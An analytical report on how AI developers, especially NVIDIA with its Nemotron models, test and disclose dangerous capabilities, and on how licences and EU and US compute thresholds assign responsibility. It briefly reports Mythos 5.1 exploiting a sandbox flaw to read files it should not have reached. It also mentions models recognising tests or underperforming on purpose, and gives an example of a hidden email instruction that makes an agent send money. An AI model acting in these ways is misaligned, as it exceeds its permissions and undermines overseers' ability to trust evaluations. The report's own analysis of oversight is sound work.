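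A test of online influence campaigns shows how much room there is for judgement in interpreting results. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy for current models and measured persuasion of simulated people. Both reasons are plausible, but they would make a low score inconclusive too, so the test could no longer provide reassurance.

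Other tests have the same problem. Once a model gets a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test cannot measure whether the next model is better, and METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5 with its hardest software tasks. Developers can write harder tests, as METR recommends, or rely more on interviews and internal data, which are harder for outsiders to check.

### Tests that a model may recognise

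A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment and writes that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe." This matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do, because good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Capability tests are less affected because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could hide one it has by performing badly on purpose.

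Anthropic found no instances of such deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1. The leading developers also test whether their models could evade oversight, and some recent results have made them less confident that monitoring will catch everything.

### Late documents and outside testers

Some developers publish their safety results only after customers have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Amazon published its evaluation of Nova Premier more than two months after releasing the model.

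Late publication prevents customers and outside experts from spotting a weak test before they are exposed to its consequences, though the testing itself may have been done on time. Even a day's delay matters for open weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

Developers may also revise a document after release. OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests to its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September, 19 days after launch, and recorded the addition in the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). A dated log is a good way to handle such changes, and NVIDIA's framework lacks one.

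Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, notes that outsiders' access varies by developer and that the companies often decide what testers may examine. Nothing requires a developer to act on what outside testers find.

Anthropic could edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.2, which is a reason for caution. But METR disclosed these terms, so readers can judge how independent the work was. METR also signed off on the final wording, and it had separately published an estimate of AI acceleration that gave Anthropic's critics a strong argument.

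Publishing a detailed system card also lets outsiders audit the reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a review that compares Anthropic's documents with those of OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, without testing the models. McCaslin and colleagues designed their reporting checklist for a similar purpose. Outsiders can do little with either approach for Nemotron's dangerous-capability testing because NVIDIA has not published any results.

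### What is fair to expect from Nvidia

Much of what Anthropic publishes has little to do with NVIDIA's business. The Mythos 5.1 card includes tests on child safety, mental health and elections, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the instructions used in Anthropic's chatbot. NVIDIA doesn't run a comparable consumer chatbot for Nemotron. A company that builds one with Ultra will choose the instructions, filters and age limits, so it is better placed to test the finished product than NVIDIA is.

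Ultra's lower ability explains some other gaps, so it would be unreasonable to criticise NVIDIA for having no equivalent of METR's study of research acceleration, or for not asking teams of experts to look for signs of CB-2. NVIDIA also has no reason to publish tests of access controls that it doesn't operate.

NVIDIA promotes Ultra for agents, so its customers need prompt injection results as much as Anthropic's do. Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks in coding, computer use and web browsing, and names the outside benchmark on which it was the company's most robust model to date. NVIDIA trained Ultra to resist prompt injection but gives no comparable result.

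Anthropic also published unflattering results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have been able to access. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and included it for transparency. NVIDIA was similarly frank about jailbreaks and malware requests in 2024, so the lack of safety scores for Ultra is harder to attribute to company habit.

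NVIDIA can also fairly be criticized for publishing no results on chemical and biological weapons, cyber or autonomy. A model that performs poorly in these areas may need less elaborate tests, but its developer needs at least a basic test to know that it performs poorly. Amazon ran such tests even though it could still withdraw its model, and NVIDIA has the staff and computing power to do the same. If NVIDIA tested Ultra and preferred to keep the details private, it could still publish which risks it tested, on which version, and whether the results affected the release.

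## Who is expected to test a model built from other companies' models

Amazon built Nova Premier and ran it on its own servers, so Amazon was responsible for testing it. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a base model, a second modifies it or trains another model on its outputs, and a third builds the result into a product. NVIDIA has played the first two roles. It modified Meta's model to make Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and it pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra itself but used outputs from other developers' models for part of its training.

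Under NVIDIA's risk framework, NVIDIA is expected to test its own models, but its model cards and licences leave much of the testing to users. The law provides little clarity because European and American rules depend mainly on how much computing went into training, and by that measure Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably exempt from the strictest duties in all of them.

### NVIDIA's stated position

In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA repeats its earlier statement that trustworthy AI is "a shared responsibility." It asks developers to make sure the model meets the requirements of their industry and use, and "addresses unforeseen product misuse." It also says that building a model into a product requires more testing, with data from the intended use.

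Most of this is reasonable. A bank that uses Ultra to answer customers knows which accounts the model can reach, which NVIDIA doesn't know. But the bank can look only for misuse of its own product. It can't do anything about someone who downloads the same weights to plan an attack, and users like that are the least likely to run safety tests.

The clearest statement by named NVIDIA staff is in the risk framework, where Simkin and colleagues distinguish a model file from a system, which adds the interface, infrastructure and logic that make a model usable. When engineers assess a model with no particular use in mind, they apply controls to the model and its data. The results go in the model card to help customers build safe systems. The framework also commits NVIDIA to testing for systemic risks before release, so the natural reading is that NVIDIA tests what the model can do and customers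 test the systems they build with it.

That is a sensible division, but it works only if NVIDIA shares its results. Ultra's card contains nothing about the model's abilities in biological weapons or hacking, so a customer who reads it can't tell whether NVIDIA has done its half. NVIDIA's half is more important for downloadable models because, as the framework acknowledges, they leave fewer ways to reduce risk, and the company can't add most safeguards after release.

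### From a licence condition to a recommendation

NVIDIA first tightened its licence terms on guardrails and then removed them. The version that NVIDIA (2024) issued on 14 June 2024, the month of Nemotron-4 340B, banned illegal uses and encouraged developers to reduce harm, but had no rule about guardrails. In the April 2025 version, NVIDIA added a rule that anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost their rights under the licence. That October, NVIDIA (2025) relaxed the rule for people who replaced the guardrail with a "substantially similar" one suited to their use.

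The separate Nemotron licence that NVIDIA (2025) issued in December 2025 has no guardrail rule or ethics terms. Nemotron 3 Ultra came out six months later under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, gives its full text and counts 19 NVIDIA models that use it. Users may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" if they pass on the licence and notices with any copies. They lose their rights if they sue someone over patents or copyright in the model, unless the other side sued first.

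NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) lists the same licence, and the Linux Foundation reports that NVIDIA plans to use it for future Nemotron models.

In Ultra's card, NVIDIA still advises users not to circumvent guardrails without putting similar ones in place. The wording is almost the same as in the October 2025 licence, but users who ignore the advice no longer face a penalty.

This change probably reduces safety very little. Someone planning a serious crime wouldn't obey a licence, and would still have the file after losing the right to use it. The old rule may even have discouraged good testing. A fair test of an open-weight model includes a version trained not to refuse, and making that version weakens a guardrail. Under the April 2025 wording, an outside laboratory that did this could have lost its right to use the model, an obstacle that OpenMDW removes.

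OpenMDW also makes users solely responsible for any "due diligence" on the model. The Linux Foundation's drafters wrote this clause for all developers who use the licence, so it is closer to an ordinary disclaimer than to a decision that NVIDIA has no duty to test. It may protect NVIDIA if a user sues, but it doesn't cancel NVIDIA's duties under public law or the promises it made in its framework and at Seoul.

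### What each company can find out

The companies in the chain have different information, so a test that is easy for one may be impossible for another.

| Position | What it is best placed to know or test | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The full pretraining data, including what it filtered out; the original model before anyone else has it | Training methods and data that others will use later |
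| Company that modifies or distils | The finished model before release, and how its abilities changed during the extra training | Private data and unpublished test results from the base model or teachers |
| Company that deploys | The tools and permissions it gives the model, its customers, and its logs of real use | What other people do with their own copies |

A base developer can imitate a misuser by retraining its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but only with the methods and teacher models available at the time. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about six months before DeepSeek released R1, so it couldn't have tested what would happen when someone trained Llama on R1's answers.

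A company that deploys a model is best placed to assess accidents and attacks involving its own product. If it gives an agent access to a payment system, for example, it can test whether a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent send money. Deploying companies are poorly suited to testing for biological weapons risks. Thousands of them may deploy the same model, few employ virologists, and they would all be repeating the same test after the weights were already public.

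### Should the modifier be responsible?

The best argument for making the company that modifies a model responsible for testing it is that only that company has the finished version while its release can still be stopped. It can also run the same test before and after its own training, to separate the ability it added from the ability the model already had. It also chose the changes, usually because it expected to profit from them.

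Cost is a serious objection to requiring tests from everyone who modifies a model, since many are students, hobbyists or small firms making minor changes. Requiring all of them to run weapons-related tests would also spread sensitive material among people with no experience of protecting it.

A rule aimed only at modifiers would also give the base developer, which supplies most of a model's knowledge, a reason to test less, because it could assume that the next company would do the testing. Malicious modifiers would ignore the rule.

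These objections are better arguments for a limited duty to test than for no duty. A developer who modifies another company's model might have to run a few inexpensive comparisons with the base model only if its own benchmarks show a large gain in science, programming or agent work, and bring in specialists only if the results are worrying. Llama-Nemotron Ultra would clearly meet the threshold for those comparisons, and NVIDIA is a large company rather than a hobbyist.

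For Nemotron 3 the argument is simpler, because NVIDIA is both the base developer and the distiller.

### How much computing went into each model

Lawmakers have mostly avoided judging capability directly and have counted training FLOP instead. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) includes two approaches to estimating the total, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. A common estimate of the second kind is:

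training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In the Nemotron 3 models, only the active parameters count toward this total.

| Model | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta's own figure | 3.8 × 10^25 |
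| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, distillation and further pretraining only | 6 × 253 billion × 153 billion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 6 × 12 billion × 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |

The important thresholds for training compute are 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in the American state laws. Nemotron-4 340B is above the European threshold. Its calculated total leaves out alignment training and the generation of synthetic data for it. Including them would raise the total, but they would have to use about four and a half times as much compute as all the pretraining to bring it to 10^26.

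NVIDIA's added training as a share of Meta's original training is the relevant figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The calculation in the table gives 0.6%, but it omits supervised training and reinforcement learning, the two stages that improved the model most.

A rough upper estimate is still possible. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 140,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning would come to 5 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, which chips rarely approach. If NVIDIA's 33 million supervised examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, a generous guess, one pass through them would add another 5 × 10^23. The total would be about 1.2 × 10^24, or just over 3% of Meta's figure. Different assumptions could double the total, but it would still be far below a third of Meta's figure.

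Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer to a threshold. Its pretraining used about two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP, leaving 3.4 × 10^24 for everything else.

Including the compute used to generate synthetic data probably doesn't close that gap. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the model's weights aren't updated. If a model as large as Ultra had written all 20 trillion pretraining tokens, that would have added 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 8.8 × 10^24, still below the threshold. In reality, much of the data came from the web, and many of the generating models were far smaller.

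Reinforcement learning is a bigger unknown. Generating and then learning from each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, so Ultra would have needed nearly 8 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to cross the 10^25 threshold. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist teachers, which adds to the total if regulators count them. Together, these stages would have had to use about half as much computing as pretraining to put Ultra over the threshold. Ultra is therefore probably below it, but the margin is too small for an outsider to be sure. NVIDIA could settle the question from its own records.

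The formula should include only the tenth of the model's 550 billion parameters that are active for any one token. Using all of them would give 6.6 × 10^25, well over the European threshold.

The compute totals also rank the models in the wrong order of capability. Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, is over the European threshold although it can handle only a few thousand words at a time. Nemotron 3 Ultra is far more capable and appears to be under it. Simkin and colleagues prefer other criteria over compute thresholds, and these models are evidence for their view. But if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, direct tests become more necessary.

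### The European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and so to pose systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the weights are released under an open licence.

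A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

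That later deadline applies to Nemotron-4 340B. If NVIDIA still offers the model in Europe, the company could probably persuade the Commission that a model from June 2024 is far from the most advanced.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which NVIDIA built from a Llama model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times the upper estimate for NVIDIA's added training. NVIDIA therefore probably isn't the provider of a new model under this rule, even though it released the model under its own name.

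That result is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying question as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case. A gain of more than 30 points on graduate-level science looks like a significant change in capability. The Commission takes a narrower view in its FAQ, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances," specifically when they exceed the one-third line. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

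Under the one-third rule, a company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Llama 3.1 405B and stay below the threshold. That is nearly twice the compute NVIDIA used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, and more than enough to trigger the systemic-risk presumption for a model built from scratch. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when the original model's training compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company modifying a model whose developer hasn't disclosed that figure could therefore face a much lower threshold than one modifying Llama.

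Crossing the threshold might not lead to much testing either. According to the FAQ, a company that modifies a model only has to document its own changes and the new training data. This keeps paperwork manageable, but a description of the changes doesn't show what the modified model can do.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to downstream companies, which excludes NVIDIA in the case of Nemotron 3 Ultra. When the original provider trains its model further, the result is still the same model, so NVIDIA must count its later training towards the 10^25 total.

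If Ultra is below 10^25 and the Commission hasn't designated it, NVIDIA has no systemic-risk duties for it. NVIDIA must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and Ultra's card links to such a summary. Providers of truly open-source models don't have to produce the detailed documentation that others owe to authorities and downstream companies. OpenMDW should make it easier to qualify for this exemption than the older licences did, because their conditions on use might not have counted as open source. The more permissive licence may therefore reduce what NVIDIA has to tell the companies that share responsibility with it.

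NVIDIA and Meta are not among the 21 companies listed as full signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear. Signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign can show it in other ways.

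A provider could comply fully with the Act without publishing dangerous-capability test results in a model card or elsewhere, because the Act's technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring the kind of disclosure missing from the Nemotron releases. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

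NVIDIA easily meets the revenue threshold, but its models don't appear to meet the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Pretraining used about a fifteenth of that amount for Nemotron 3 Ultra and less than a fifth for Nemotron-4 340B. NVIDIA would have to train a model of Ultra's size on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

California's threshold counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law is less clear about who is responsible for a model that two companies trained in turn. It seems to define a frontier developer as a company that itself used, or planned to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Under that reading, a company could modify another developer's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. This question does not arise for Llama-Nemotron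 Ultra, because Meta's and NVIDIA's training together used only about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use the 10^26 threshold and take effect at the start of 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The state later brought the act closer to California's law and may have removed that clause.

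NVIDIA's risk framework dates from August 2025, the month before California enacted SB 53. Simkin and colleagues, who wrote it, don't mention the law and evidently didn't write it as an SB 53 framework. NVIDIA may have published a separate one since, but it would need one only if it had trained, or started training, a model above the threshold.

### The gap that distillation opens

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities come from the compute used in its own training. Distillation weakens that assumption because a student model can use little compute to learn from answers that its teachers needed very large training runs to produce.

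Five companies could each train a teacher model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. A sixth company could then train a student model with 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, using the best answers from each teacher. Training all six models would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, but no single company would have crossed it. The student might combine one teacher's knowledge of chemistry with another's skill at using tools, and nobody would have a legal duty to test that combination.

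The AI Act's recitals partly address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. But producing an answer takes very little compute compared with training the model that produced it. Even under the extreme assumption that a model of Ultra's size wrote all of Ultra's pretraining data, the total rose by only a third.

Adding every teacher's training to the student's total would count too much, because the teachers would have learned many of the same things. A student trained on a few thousand of a teacher's translations would also gain almost none of that teacher's other abilities. The rule would put developers who disclose their teachers, as NVIDIA does for most of its synthetic data, at a disadvantage to those who don't.

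Nemotron 3 Ultra is a milder case than the imaginary student. Much of the teaching concerned harmless subjects such as mathematics and software repair. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for biological, cyber and AI research risks, and CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability before Ultra came out. But those tests don't cover what Ultra can do after learning from several teachers at once and then going through NVIDIA's own reinforcement learning.

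The Commission could close the gap in Europe by using its power to designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of compute. But it needs evidence that the model matches the most advanced ones. If the developer publishes no dangerous-capability results and has no duty to produce any, that evidence has to come from the Commission's scientific panel or from outsiders who download the weights after release.

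Shared development raises a similar problem, which NVIDIA will face with the Nemotron 4 models it plans to build with partner laboratories. The European guidelines are more helpful here. Freshfields explains that when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, or sometimes the group itself. If NVIDIA coordinates the work, it will probably be the provider, and it could agree with its partners before training starts on who will run the dangerous-capability tests.
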